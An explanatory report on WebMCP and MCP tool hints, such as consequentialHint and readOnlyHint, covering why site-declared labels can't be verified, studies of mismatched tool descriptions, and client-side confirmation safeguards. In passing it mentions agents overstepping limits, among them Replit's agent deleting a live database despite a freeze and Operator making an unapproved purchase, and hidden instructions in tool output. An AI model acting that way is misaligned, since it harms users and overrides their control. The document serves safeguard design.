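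Even an honest provider will have trouble labelling a purchase. The project recommends setting destructiveHint to false for operations that only add something. A developer who follows this advice would label both placing an order and sending an email as non-destructive, since each only adds a record. A client that warns only about destructive tools would then let the agent buy things without warning the user. A stricter client could ask about every tool that isn't read-only, but it would also interrupt the user each time the agent added an item to a shopping cart, because none of the four hints reliably distinguishes that from placing an order.

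### WebMCP's three hints

Chrome for Developers recommends three hints to sites that offer tools through WebMCP, in guidance it last updated on 1 September 2026.

A site should set readOnlyHint on tools that don't change state, which helps the agent decide when to ask for confirmation. The hint has the same meaning in MCP, and in both cases it doesn't cover what data a call discloses. For example, a dress search tool that asks whether the customer is pregnant is read-only, so a client that never asks for confirmation before using read-only tools would send the answer without prompting the user.

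The second hint, untrustedContentHint, marks tools whose output includes material from users or outside sources. A shop would set it on a tool that fetches customer reviews, so the agent checks the text more carefully for hidden instructions. WebMCP has no open-world hint. At the group's meeting on 14 May 2026, Huang argued that such a hint makes no sense on the web, which is always open. Labelling the output is also more precise, because a shop can mark its reviews as untrusted and leave its opening hours unmarked.

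consequentialHint is for actions that have high stakes or can't be undone. Chrome's examples are booking travel and transferring money. When a site sets it to true, the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm before the tool runs. MCP lacks this label, which lets a site distinguish checking out from adding an item to the cart.

### Registering and calling a checkout tool

The "finalizeCart" tool, whose name left it unclear whether it would show the cart or buy its contents, could look like this with a better description and a hint:

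```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "finalizeCart",
  description: "Places the order and charges the saved card.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      cartId: { type: "string" },
      total: { type: "number", description: "Full price in euros" }
    },
    required: ["cartId", "total"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  async execute({ cartId, total }) {
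    return await shop.placeOrder(cartId, total);
  }
});
```

The site sets only one hint for finalizeCart, and the browser sets the others to false. A shared browser test, listed in July 2026 by Searchfox, a search engine for browser source code, registers a tool with one hint and checks that the omitted one comes back as false. The client therefore receives finalizeCart marked as consequential, not read-only and not returning untrusted content.

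Suppose the user has asked the agent to buy the shoes in the cart if they cost less than 90 euros. The model chooses finalizeCart and fills in the cart's number and a total of 84.50. A client that uses the hint as Chrome intends would then:

1. hold the call back and look up the tool's hints;
2. find that consequentialHint is true, and show the user the proposed order with its total;
3. run the function if the user approves, or tell the model about the refusal, in which case nothing reaches the shop;
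4. pass the shop's reply to the model.

The hint only gives the client a reason to ask the user for confirmation. The details the user needs must come from elsewhere, so this version of the tool takes the total as an input. A prompt built from the inputs of Jen's flyer-printing tool would have left out the price. The shop's server would also have to reject the order if the real total were higher than the one the user saw.

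If the connection fails in step 3, the client can't tell from the hints whether it is safe to try again, because WebMCP has no idempotent hint. A careful client would check the list of recent orders first.

Chrome's guidance allows a client to ask for the user's approval but doesn't require it. According to W3C's minutes of a meeting on 11 December 2025, Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could require consent with a "MUST", the word standards use for an obligation. He also said he didn't think web specifications ever prescribe a particular user interface, so even a strict rule would leave each browser to design its own prompt.

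Now suppose the developer forgets the line with the hint. According to *WebMCP — browser-native tools for agents*, an independent guide for developers, every WebMCP hint is false unless the site sets it to true. The checkout tool would then look safer than it is, because it would appear to make only a minor change, like a tool for adding shoes to a cart. In MCP, by contrast, a missing hint makes a client more careful.

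The guide also advises developers never to write "false" explicitly, because leaving the hint out means the same thing. A client therefore cannot tell whether a developer judged the tool harmless or never considered the question. To be safe, it could ask the user to approve every tool that isn't read-only, but then consequentialHint would have no effect.

Setting consequentialHint to true can only make a client more careful, so the client can act on that value even when it knows nothing about the site. At worst, the user sees an unnecessary prompt.

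### Reversible, destructive or consequential

In April 2026, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft contained only one hint, readOnlyHint, which let a client distinguish reading from writing but not a trivial change from a serious one. The group already had two related proposals among its open issues on GitHub, one for hints about the side effects of tools (issue 53) and one for a way to manage permission for specific actions, such as destructive ones (issue 44).

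At the December meeting, the group discussed two dangers in issue 44. If the site and the agent each ask for approval, the user has to confirm the same action twice. If the browser's prompt contains text from the site, users may trust a malicious site's wording because it seems to come from the browser. A true-or-false hint avoids at least the second danger, because the browser can write the prompt itself.

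Hofmann then opened issue 176, "Hint for reversible or consequential actions", which the group debated on 14 May. The argument for a "reversible" label came from research on how people use software. People explore an interface by trying things and undoing them, and an agent should be able to do the same. With such a label, an agent could draft an email freely and stop before sending it. Hofmann said the group seemed to agree that "reversible" was the right signal, but he raised the example of a calendar invitation that goes to other people, which the label doesn't settle.

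"Destructive" had the advantage of being familiar to developers who already wrote MCP tools, because MCP uses the word. Huang traced it to the four basic operations on stored data: creating, reading, updating and deleting. Hofmann doubted that there were enough uses for it in its narrowest sense. That doubt seems justified on the web, where many of the actions people worry about create something, such as an order or a message.

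Huang objected that developers could apply "consequential" too loosely. He saw reversibility as the larger category, with consequential actions as a subset. For the calendar invitation, he suggested combining labels, perhaps "destructive" with something similar to MCP's open-world hint. Hofmann proposed "noticeable by other people" for that purpose. Benjamin VanderSloot, who spoke for Mozilla at a later meeting, used the shopping cart to counter Huang's view that the web is always open, and asked whether the group wanted to match MCP at all.

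Applying the three words to these examples, and to a purchase, gives roughly the following results.

| Action | Reversible? | Destructive? | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Yes | No | No |
| Send an email | No | No | Often |
| Invite colleagues to a meeting | Partly, since they have already seen it | Not in the narrow sense | Depends on who they are |
| Add shoes to a cart | Yes | No | No |
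| Place an order | Usually for a limited time | No | Yes |

"Destructive" is the least useful of the three words here because it puts every row in the same category. "Reversible" works well for email and the cart but is awkward for orders, which a customer can often cancel within an hour or return within a month. "Consequential" classifies orders most sensibly, but developers have to judge whether it applies, while the other two words describe something closer to a fact.

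Farolino questioned whether any label could fit every case. He pointed out that a developer can put the relevant facts in the tool's description, for example that a calendar event may involve someone important and can't be undone. This gives an agent more information than a single true-or-false value, and the agent can compare it with what the user wanted.

Hofmann replied that the hint is meant for the client, not the model. The group was designing for cases where people trust the model less, and a client that can read a label in code can keep certain tools away from the model altogether. Huang gave the example of a user who asks only for research. The client can then remove every tool that isn't read-only, and it will do so the same way every time. Hofmann added that small developers without the resources of a large technology company should also be able to build compliant agents. Such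 an agent can check a label with one line of code, but it would need a capable model to judge free text.

WebMCP has both labels and descriptions. The argument for a label is stronger when the goal is to enforce a limit, as Summer Yue's lost instruction suggests, but descriptions are still better for judging whether an action suits the user's purpose.

Farolino also suggested that a site could state, when it registers a tool, that the tool will involve the user. VanderSloot liked a related idea, that readOnlyHint would imply that no user interaction follows. Huang objected to pushing developers towards a particular prompt, because users may feel they have already made their decision with the agent.

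The group ended the discussion by agreeing to identify use cases for hints, but did not choose a word. A separate proposal on GitHub suggested a label called humanInTheLoopHint, with four levels. A site would set it to "none" for a lookup, "notify" for a temporary change of settings, "review" for preparing a draft, or "confirm" for sending an email or deleting a file. The default would be "confirm", so an unlabelled checkout tool would trigger a prompt. The browser could always be stricter than the label required. The drawback is that the label describes how the client should behave, which a shop may want to influence, for example to make purchases easier.

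By 1 September, Chrome's guidance recommended consequentialHint. The minutes of the group's meetings on 14 May, 25 June and 20 August record no decision to adopt it, so they don't include its supporters' final reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' study of app actions, annotators agreed far more often on an action's overall impact than on its reversibility. Developers may likewise find it easier to say that an action matters than whether someone can undo it, which is one practical argument for the hint.

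The choice of word also had an effect on safety that doesn't appear in the May minutes. Each WebMCP hint is false by default, so with a hint named "consequential", every unlabelled tool counts as minor. If the hint had been named "reversible", unlabelled tools would have counted as irreversible, and clients would have had a reason to ask the user for approval.

### Where the hint and the draft stand

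The evidence on whether Chrome supports consequentialHint is mixed. Chrome's own guidance to developers is to use it, and the independent guide lists it as part of WebMCP in a version from 14 November 2026. But the browser test from July expects only readOnlyHint and untrustedContentHint. In August, Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, listed three labels for WebMCP tools in its debugging protocol, which developers use to inspect and control the browser. The labels cover read-only tools, untrusted content, and forms that an agent may submit automatically. Selenium's *Class Annotation*, which documents the protocol for people who automate Chrome 152, lists the same three.

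A debugging protocol can lag behind the features available to web pages, so the hint's absence from the protocol doesn't prove that Chrome ignores it. Most likely, the group added consequentialHint to its design in the late summer and browser support was still arriving. Browsers silently drop settings of this kind that they don't recognise, so a site could set the hint in an older version of Chrome, get no error message and have no protection. Developers can check by asking the browser for its list of tools and seeing whether the hint is still there.

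WebMCP is still a draft. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that Chrome's trial runs through version 156, and that the draft dropped two functions in March and replaced another within weeks. In June the Community Group was preparing to move the work to a Working Group, which can produce W3C standards. W3C's minutes of the June meeting show that participants from Mozilla and elsewhere favoured moving it forward.

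The group also asked for three reviews that month, and none had produced a formal answer by 20 August, according to W3C's minutes:

- **Architecture.** The Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which checks whether new features suit the web as a whole, was still discussing the proposal and had given no date for its response.
- **Privacy.** Reviewers had taken on the request and heard an introduction to the draft in July.
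- **Security.** Two groups had held sessions on WebMCP in July, and one expert had shared a draft threat model, which sets out who might attack the system and how.

W3C TAG members have doubts about a separate route for agents, and they also see a risk for people with disabilities. *Incubation*, a record of TAG discussions, mentions developers who fill accessibility labels with text for agents, although those labels exist for people who use screen readers and similar aids. In the same discussion, one member wanted the group to "remain positive" while it collected the criticism.

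Browser makers also disagree about WebMCP. Farolino reports that Mozilla supports the version in which a page's code registers tools. Gustafson's *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's engine, recently opposed the proposal. The team would prefer to improve the layers of a page that people, assistive technology and agents already share. If Apple keeps to this view, sites could use consequentialHint for agents in Chrome but not in Safari.

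The group scheduled a meeting in Dublin for 27 October, during W3C's annual gathering. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a discussion paper prepared for that week on behalf of W3C's strategy team, proposes actions for the security and privacy groups and pairs requirements for agents with requirements for users. The paper was written to gather feedback and contains no decisions. It is unclear whether the Dublin meeting changed anything for hints or brought the three reviews closer to completion. On 5 November, *WebMCP: web pages as tools for agents*, an unofficial guide that follows the group's status page, still described WebMCP as a Community Group draft with trials in Chrome and Edge. It listed Firefox's and Safari's positions as under discussion, so Apple's opposition may not yet be formal.

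### Who supplies hints, and who acts on them

MCP's hints have been available for longer, and developers use them unevenly. The Model Context Protocol project's review reports that many servers offer tools without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A missing hint does little harm if the client assumes the worst, but a lenient client may run an unlabelled delete tool without asking the user. The review gives no figures showing how common either problem is.

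The most common use of hints is deciding when to ask for confirmation. According to the review, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest thing in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of its users had turned on. This suggests that a minority of users will accept a less capable agent in return for safety.

Most clients also treat the decision to install a server as a sign of trust, and don't distinguish further between a company's own server and a stranger's. With WebMCP, users don't install a server, because the tools arrive with the page. In August 2026, OpenAI added WebMCP to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app, making it the first widely available WebMCP client. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*, ChatGPT instead asks for permission before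 it interacts with a site, and an arrow in the address bar shows whether a tool can read data or make changes.

ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before it buys or deletes something, changes account settings, sends a message or shares personal information. OpenAI describes these cases by the kind of action, not as responses to a hint. If the app follows that description, it should ask before a purchase even when the shop has left out consequentialHint, and the hint would be one of several factors in whether it asks.

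One company can label tools for a very large number of sites. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, put ten WebMCP tools on every storefront built with its Liquid system. Any label Shopify gives one of these tools, whether correct or mistaken, affects all these shops. Shopify has avoided the hardest labelling problem because its checkout tool takes the customer to the checkout page but leaves them to place the order.

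Developers of MCP clients want different things from hints. Those who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach. Companies that use MCP internally want more labels than the protocol has. By March 2026, five proposals for new hints or related features were open, including labels for secrets, for unsafe output and for how sensitive a tool's data is. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote the proposal on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in their own products.

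The project judges a new hint by whether it would change what a client does. Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, said of an early draft of one proposal that he couldn't see how it would change a client's behaviour. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic is now considering the proposals. Its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, allows it to make recommendations but not binding decisions.

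The interest group is also considering whether clients should evaluate some hints when the agent calls a tool, instead of relying on what the provider declared beforehand. This would help with tools whose consequences depend on their inputs. Currently, a tool for transferring money has the same hints whether the agent sends two euros or twenty thousand.

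## Why a site's own declaration cannot show what an action does

A tool's self-declared intent is what the site says the tool does, through its name, description and hints. This can differ from what the tool actually does. Even if the site supplied a new hint at each call, the client would still be relying on the site's own claim.

WebMCP's designers acknowledge in their own document that "there is no guarantee that the WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." Jones (2025), who quoted this line when commenting on a W3C security group's discussion, thought it got to the core of the problem. Without a separate check, he wrote, an agent could start ordering goods from Amazon on his credit card, and he expected to be stuck with the bill.

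### The label and the code have one author

*WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) lets the page that registers a tool also handle calls to it, so in the finalizeCart code the hint is a few lines from the function that places the order. If the developer replaced "consequentialHint: true" with "readOnlyHint: true", the client would treat the tool differently, but the function would place the same order.

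A browser can't learn what the action does by reading the function, although it has the code and runs it, because the function only passes the cart's number and the total to the shop's server. The browser can see where the request goes, what it contains and what comes back, but not whether the server saves a draft, reserves the shoes or charges the card. The shop could also change which of these the server does without changing anything on the page. With a remote MCP server, the client doesn't have the function to read.

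Neither the browser nor any outside party tests readOnlyHint or vouches for it, and setting it doesn't stop the tool from writing data. The browser controls access to the user's camera, so a page gets no picture until the user agrees, whatever the page claims about its purpose. But the browser has no such control over a shop's order system.

A hint is evidence of what the developer wants the client to believe. If the developer is honest and careful, the hint also matches what the tool does, and is useful. On this basis, Chrome for Developers (2026) argues that declaring what an element is for is more reliable than a long series of clicks that the agent has to interpret, because the agent no longer has to infer the purpose from a button's appearance. That seems right, but a declaration prevents only the agent's misreadings, and the site's own statement may still be mistaken or deceptive.

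Ordinary buttons have the same weakness, since one labelled "View cart" can charge a card, and people have always relied on websites not to do that. The difference is that a client may now skip its confirmation step because of what the site declares. Language models also tend to accept these declarations. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes how an agent reads tool descriptions as trusted context before it fills in a tool's inputs, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out that MCP lets providers write those descriptions however they like. Even a second model that checks the first may depend on the site's wording. For example, one check that Chrome for Developers suggests compares the user's request with the tool's inputs and its name, which the site chose.

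### Lies, mistakes, ambiguity and change

A site can lie about what its tools do. In the simplest case, described in Model Context Protocol's review of hints, a server marks a tool as read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. The false label takes one line of code. The fake Walmart shop that Guardio built could have labelled its checkout tool as a product search, and a client that trusted the label would have had no reason to ask the user to confirm the purchase.

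Honest developers also get declarations wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a tool for placing orders on the MAX trading exchange. According to its description, a prompt would require the user's explicit approval before an order went through, but the code submitted the order directly. The developer may have planned the prompt and never built it, or removed it later. A client that relied on the description might skip its own prompt to avoid asking the user twice, and the order would then go through without the user being asked.

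Some of these mistakes come from how developers produce descriptions. MCP's Python toolkit can use the comment at the top of a function as the tool's description. Programmers usually write such comments for other programmers, who can read the code underneath, so they may leave out details that are obvious from the code, which the agent doesn't see.

Ambiguity differs from both because the declaration may be true. "Process local files" could describe a tool that searches files, renames them or deletes them. Huang's slides list the finalizeCart example under "Misrepresentation of intent". The note that this isn't really a security concern is reasonable for an honest shop, which can fix the name or add a hint.

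The note is less convincing as advice to someone designing a client. The client can't determine whether the shop chose "finalizeCart" carelessly or deliberately, and the user pays the same amount in both cases. A dishonest shop may even prefer an ambiguous name to a false one, because it can later claim that the agent misread it. Automated checks are also weakest against ambiguous descriptions. Shi and colleagues tested a program they built to compare descriptions with code, using 40 artificial examples of each type of mismatch. It caught all 40 tools that did something entirely different from their descriptions, but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous ones. An earlier method, which they rebuilt for comparison, caught three. Someone hiding a purchase from such a checker would therefore do better with a vague description than a false one.

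Finally, a declaration can be accurate when the developer writes it and become misleading later. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending email. Fifteen versions had worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Anyone who had tested the server earlier would have approved it, with good reason. The change wouldn't have made any of MCP's four hints false, since the tool had always sent email to outside parties.

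*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool's definition or behaviour is the same as when the user authorised it. A client can store a fingerprint of the definition, called a hash, and compare it at each use, or it can insist on one specific version of a package. But a server may load part of its code from elsewhere while it is running, so its behaviour can change even though the package stays the same. A website has no fixed version for the user to authorise, since the site can send a different page on every visit.

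An action's effect can change with the circumstances even if the code stays the same. A tool that starts a subscription may be free during a trial and charge the saved card a month later. The effect can also depend on other actions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that has a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip and books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both tools work correctly, but the two bookings together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight that the airline won't refund. No label on either tool could have shown this problem, because it comes from the combination of the two bookings.

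### Why a warning needs less trust than a reassurance

None of this makes hints worthless, because a false hint does very different amounts of harm depending on its direction.

| | The hint makes the client more careful ("consequential") | The hint makes the client less careful ("read-only") |
|---|---|---|
| Honest site | The client asks before a purchase, as it should | The client skips a prompt that nobody needed |
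| Dishonest site | The user sees an unnecessary prompt | The client runs a harmful action without asking |

A client cannot tell from a hint whether the site is honest, so it has to allow for the worst that could happen if the hint is false. Falsely marking an action "consequential" only adds an unnecessary click, but falsely marking one "read-only" can lead to a purchase or deletion that the user never approved. The client should therefore act on a "read-only" hint only if the source is already trusted.

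How much trust does it need? Suppose that a prompt costs the user c in time and attention, that a harmful action costs L, and that a tool marked as read-only turns out to be harmful with probability p. Skipping the prompt makes sense only if

p × L < c.

If a prompt is as bad for the user as losing five cents, and an unwanted order costs 100 euros, p has to be below 0.0005, or one in 2,000. These figures are invented, but a loss is often thousands of times larger than the inconvenience of a click, so even a fairly small share of false labels is too many. An action that can do at most a few cents of damage needs much less trust.

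MCP's developers argued about this before they adopted hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. According to MCP's review, the project compromised by calling everything a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

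Following Hosmer's rule loses little in MCP, because the defaults are already so cautious that a warning from an unknown server adds almost nothing. In WebMCP, every hint is false by default, so following the rule would mean ignoring two useful warnings, consequentialHint and untrustedContentHint.

A site that marked every tool as consequential would interrupt the user with so many needless prompts that the user might click through later ones without reading them. A client can limit this by detecting when one site asks for far more confirmations than others.

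The larger problem is that nothing forces a site to give the warning. A dishonest shop using WebMCP can leave `consequentialHint` off its checkout tool without stating anything false, whereas a dishonest MCP server has to make a false statement before a cautious client will relax its checks.

An honest shop may also hesitate to use the hint, because a confirmation step gives the customer another chance to walk away, and the shop may fear losing sales to competitors that leave the hint out. Some of those lost sales would be orders the customer never wanted, so the shop would also avoid returns and disputed charges. That may be reason enough to use the hint if goods are expensive to take back, but a shop that sells cheap downloads without refunds has much less to gain. Either way, the shop decides whether the client gets a warning, and the customer bears most of the risk if the client doesn't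 get one.

### How often tool declarations are wrong

In the best measurement so far, Shi and colleagues compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, with the code behind them. Their program, DCIChecker, gathers the function that handles a call, the other functions it relies on (up to three steps away) and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. It then queries a language model twice, once on whether the description matches the code and once on whether it fails to match. If the two answers conflict, a third query decides between them.

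The model's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. On 400 real tools that people had also checked, it found only 47 per cent of the mismatches when asked whether the description was consistent. When asked whether the description was inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. With both questions and the deciding query, 96 per cent of the mismatches it reported were real.

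DCIChecker reported mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93 per cent of the total. The rate was 11.2 per cent after excluding the 2,170 tools that had no usable description to compare. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because people who checked 200 of the tools that the program had passed found that five were inconsistent. If the same share applies to all the tools it passed, it missed nearly 400, and the rate is about 13 per cent. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five cases.

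Most of these mismatches wouldn't cause an unapproved action. The most common type, 35 per cent of cases, was a description that promised more than the code delivered. Usually that only makes the tool disappointing, but it is serious if the missing feature is a safeguard, as with the trading exchange. About a quarter of the mismatches, or close to 3 per cent of the tools with descriptions, were undeclared side effects. One was a PDF converter that claimed to work locally but uploaded the user's file to an outside service. A client that treated this converter as harmless would have sent out a private document without asking the user.

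The errors were also unevenly spread. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up about 8 per cent of the sample but accounted for 60 per cent of the cases, and tools on the same server often had the same type of error. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared templates and habits explain this. Finding one inconsistent tool is therefore a good reason to check the others on the same server. But 35 per cent of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, so a client can't avoid the problem by excluding a few bad providers.

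This study compares code with descriptions, not with hints. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring hints in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They studied tools from 1,000 code repositories in MCP's official registry and counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval unless a tool was marked as read-only or non-destructive. Among the destructive tools their search program flagged, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4 per cent of tool-client pairs, because its own hints would exempt it. When they included destructive tools the program had missed, the figure was at least 10.6 per cent.

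Some developers whose tools fall in the 5.4 per cent may have followed MCP's guidance, since a message or a payment can count as an operation that only adds something. These percentages therefore aren't simply a rate of false hints. Either way, the payment goes through without the user being prompted.

A client that does not assume an undeclared tool is safe would catch most destructive tools, but it would also ask the user about many harmless ones. By the same calculation, for tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of cases in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent.

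Missing hints are more common than wrong ones, though estimates of how many tools lack them vary. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that run on the user's own computer. The 195 that started successfully had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 per cent had no hints. On every server with tools, either all the tools had hints or none did, which suggests that developers decide about hints once for the whole server. In a hand-picked group of well-known servers, 41.5 per cent of tools had no hints, so studies that look only at popular servers underestimate how often hints are missing. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5 per cent.

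Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found at least one hint on 74 per cent. But a single publisher supplied 45 per cent of all the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8 per cent. A hint may therefore come from a template rather than a judgement about the tool. Only 3.1 per cent of all tools declared a destructive operation, and this share hardly changes without the large publisher. Many of the others may really be harmless, since the study didn't examine what the tools did. Still, the hints a client receives are mostly reassurances, which it should believe only from a trusted source.

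Few clients currently rely on hints. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source clients and toolkits, and in 39 of them a destructive hint changed nothing. Only one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, used a rule based on hints to decide whether to ask about an ordinary call. VS Code, a code editor, asks by default but skips the prompt for tools marked as read-only, which is the hint that requires the most trust. False hints probably do little damage while so few clients act on them, but for the same reason a developer who gets a hint wrong may never find out.

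### Earlier labels: HTTP, P3P and app stores

Web software has acted on untested labels before. Every browser request carries a method, a word that indicates the kind of request. GET is for fetching something, and POST is for submitting something, such as an order. The HTTP standard, which governs these requests, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the client isn't asking for any change on the server. This label is the oldest widely used read-only hint.

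In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made pages seem faster by fetching the links on them before the user clicked. It assumed that GET requests were safe, meaning that they would not change anything on the site. But many web applications used ordinary links for actions such as "delete this", so the accelerator deleted things when it followed them. The software company 37signals, whose customers lost data, warned other developers. Some sites had protected their delete links with a box asking "Are you sure?", but the box appeared only when someone clicked, and the accelerator requested the address directly.

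Google had followed the standard, but the sites had not, and people lost data. As far as is known, no site meant to deceive anyone. The wrong label had been harmless for years because people clicked "delete" only when they wanted to delete something, and it became dangerous once a program relied on it. MCP and WebMCP hints may well contain similar errors that will surface only when more clients rely on them to skip prompts. A browser also can't make a tool read-only just by restricting it to GET requests, since the server may still change something in response.

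The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002, failed in a different way. It let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. Internet Explorer used a short version of these descriptions, written in three- and four-letter codes, to decide whether to block a site's cookies. Sites therefore had a reason to send codes that the browser would accept, whether or not they were accurate.

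Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected these short policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. The sites with errors included 21 of the 100 most visited, and 134 that held a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe. Thousands of sites used the same invalid policy, which developers had recommended to one another to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies. Under the browser's default settings, 98 per cent of the invalid policies left the cookies unblocked. The researchers could detect policies that were malformed or contradicted themselves, but not well-formed policies that were false, so a third is probably an underestimate of how many were wrong.

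A read-only hint gives sites the same kind of incentive. If clients skip the prompt for read-only tools, and developers find that prompts reduce sales, they will see the label as a way to avoid the prompt. Some will copy it from a forum post without thinking of it as a claim about what their tool does.

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label declaring what data an app collects before it will list the app in its App Store, but it relies on the developers' own answers. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined 1,759 iPhone apps, of which about a fifth claimed to collect no data. Roughly four fifths of that group contained at least one software library used for tracking, and about two thirds contacted a known tracking company's domain when first opened. The contact with tracking domains is the stronger evidence, because an app can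 include a library without using all of it. Some developers probably didn't know what the libraries did, and a shop that adds someone else's checkout code to its page could easily be in the same position.

The researchers could run these apps and watch what data left the phone. Checking a shop's checkout tool the same way would require placing real orders, and even then the results would show only what the shop did that day.

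### When a client has reason to believe a hint

According to Model Context Protocol's review, the case for hints is strongest when the client knows the provider. A company that runs its own MCP servers knows who wrote the tools, can read the code and can discipline people who label them badly, so it can reasonably use hints to decide which actions need approval. The review calls this graduated trust, in which a client gives the same hint more weight from some servers than from others. A browser could similarly keep a list of sites whose hints it accepts.

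This approach protects mainly against lies. A well-known shop can still forget a label or copy the wrong one, especially if its developers are adding tools to thousands of pages. The approach also doesn't help with the many small sites that no client has assessed.

An audited registry could make less familiar providers easier to trust. Shi and colleagues recommend that an independent auditor compare each tool with its declaration before the registry lists it. Their results suggest that a program can do much of this work, but performance varies a lot between programs. Afsar cites a large study of security scanners for MCP servers in which people checked a sample of the alerts and confirmed fewer than half. Auditors who rely on such scanners will either reject many sound servers or learn to ignore the alerts.

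Audits also become outdated. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in MCP's official registry over 89 days. Within any 30 days, about 12 per cent of entries changed, and 3.3 per cent had changes to their descriptions. Rechecking the 5 per cent of servers that had changed most often in the past would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed, because most of them had no earlier changes. It would also miss new servers entirely. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking a server whenever its hash changes, and going through the whole registry from time to time.

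That would not have helped with postmark-mcp, where the harmful change was in the code. Bharti also notes that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. The registry descriptions in this study are also short summaries of whole servers, not the tool descriptions that an agent reads. A dishonest shop's website could also recognise an auditor's visit and serve an honest page, then serve customers a different one.

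Reputation takes time to build. A shop that has traded for ten years has something to lose if its "read-only" tool turns out to charge cards, especially if clients stop trusting its hints afterwards, but a fraudulent shop built last week does not. Many MCP servers are also too short-lived to form a reputation. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6 per cent of confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared within three days between measurements. Customers may not be able to report a false hint either, because they see the unexpected charge but not the label that let it through.

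The MCP project's review separates hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. A hint should still be useful when some providers get it wrong. If a label is useful only when it is true, the review argues, the guarantee should come from the system that grants access or runs the code. By this test, consequentialHint works as a hint from any site, but readOnlyHint works only between parties that already trust each other.

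A site can enforce a "read-only" label by giving the tools that carry it, such as search, a separate credential that its server refuses to accept for orders or deletions. If a developer then labels an ordering tool as read-only by mistake, the server rejects the order and someone notices the error. Replit introduced this kind of separation after its agent deleted a live database despite a written freeze. The separation works well against honest mistakes and agents that exceed their limits, but it doesn't restrain a dishonest site, which controls both the credential and the server that checks it. Any limit on that site has to come from a party it doesn't control, such as the user's client or bank.

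## How the agent or browser judges an action for itself

A client can allow an action, block it or ask the user without relying on a site's hints. It has access to the user's request, the site the agent is on, and whether the agent is about to scroll, click or upload a file. Developers use this information in four main ways. They train the model to ask before certain kinds of action, use a second model to compare each action with the user's request, write fixed rules in ordinary code, or decide what the task allows before the agent reads any web page. Google and OpenAI combine several of these methods in their browser agents, because each misses things that another can catch.

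### Training the model to ask

The simplest method is to give the model a list of actions that need the user's approval. In January 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the instructions for Operator, the OpenAI agent that later bought Fowler's eggs. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the part on confirmations, which told Operator to ask before the final step of any task with outside side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This rule distinguishes filling a cart from checking out, which none of MCP's four hints can do. A few sentences were enough because a model can apply a written rule to pages its writers have never seen.

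The model also uses more information than any other check, since its input includes the request, the conversation and the page. It can infer that a button labelled "Continue" will place the order because the button comes at the end of a checkout. But an attacker can add text to the page, and the model may fail to apply the rule, as it did with Fowler's order.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's report on its safety tests, gives a rough idea of how many errors safeguards need to catch. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a food delivery order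 for the wrong item, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

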